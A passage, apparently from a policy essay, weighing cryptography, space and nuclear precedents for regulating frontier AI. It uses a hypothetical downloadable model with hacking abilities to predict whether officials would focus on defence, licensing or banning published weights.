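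Treating frontier AI like nuclear technology would require much bigger changes, including licences to train models and a group of chip suppliers that makes inspection a condition of sale.

A downloadable model with hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos would help test these predictions. Officials following the cryptography precedent would accept that they could not recall the model and would focus on defence. Those following the space precedent would license the next such model, and those following the nuclear precedent would make it a crime to publish such weights. The cryptography prediction seems the most likely if the first such model comes from China, because an American law could not stop its release. If it comes from an American company, the space prediction becomes more plausible, since Congress would have a domestic developer to license.
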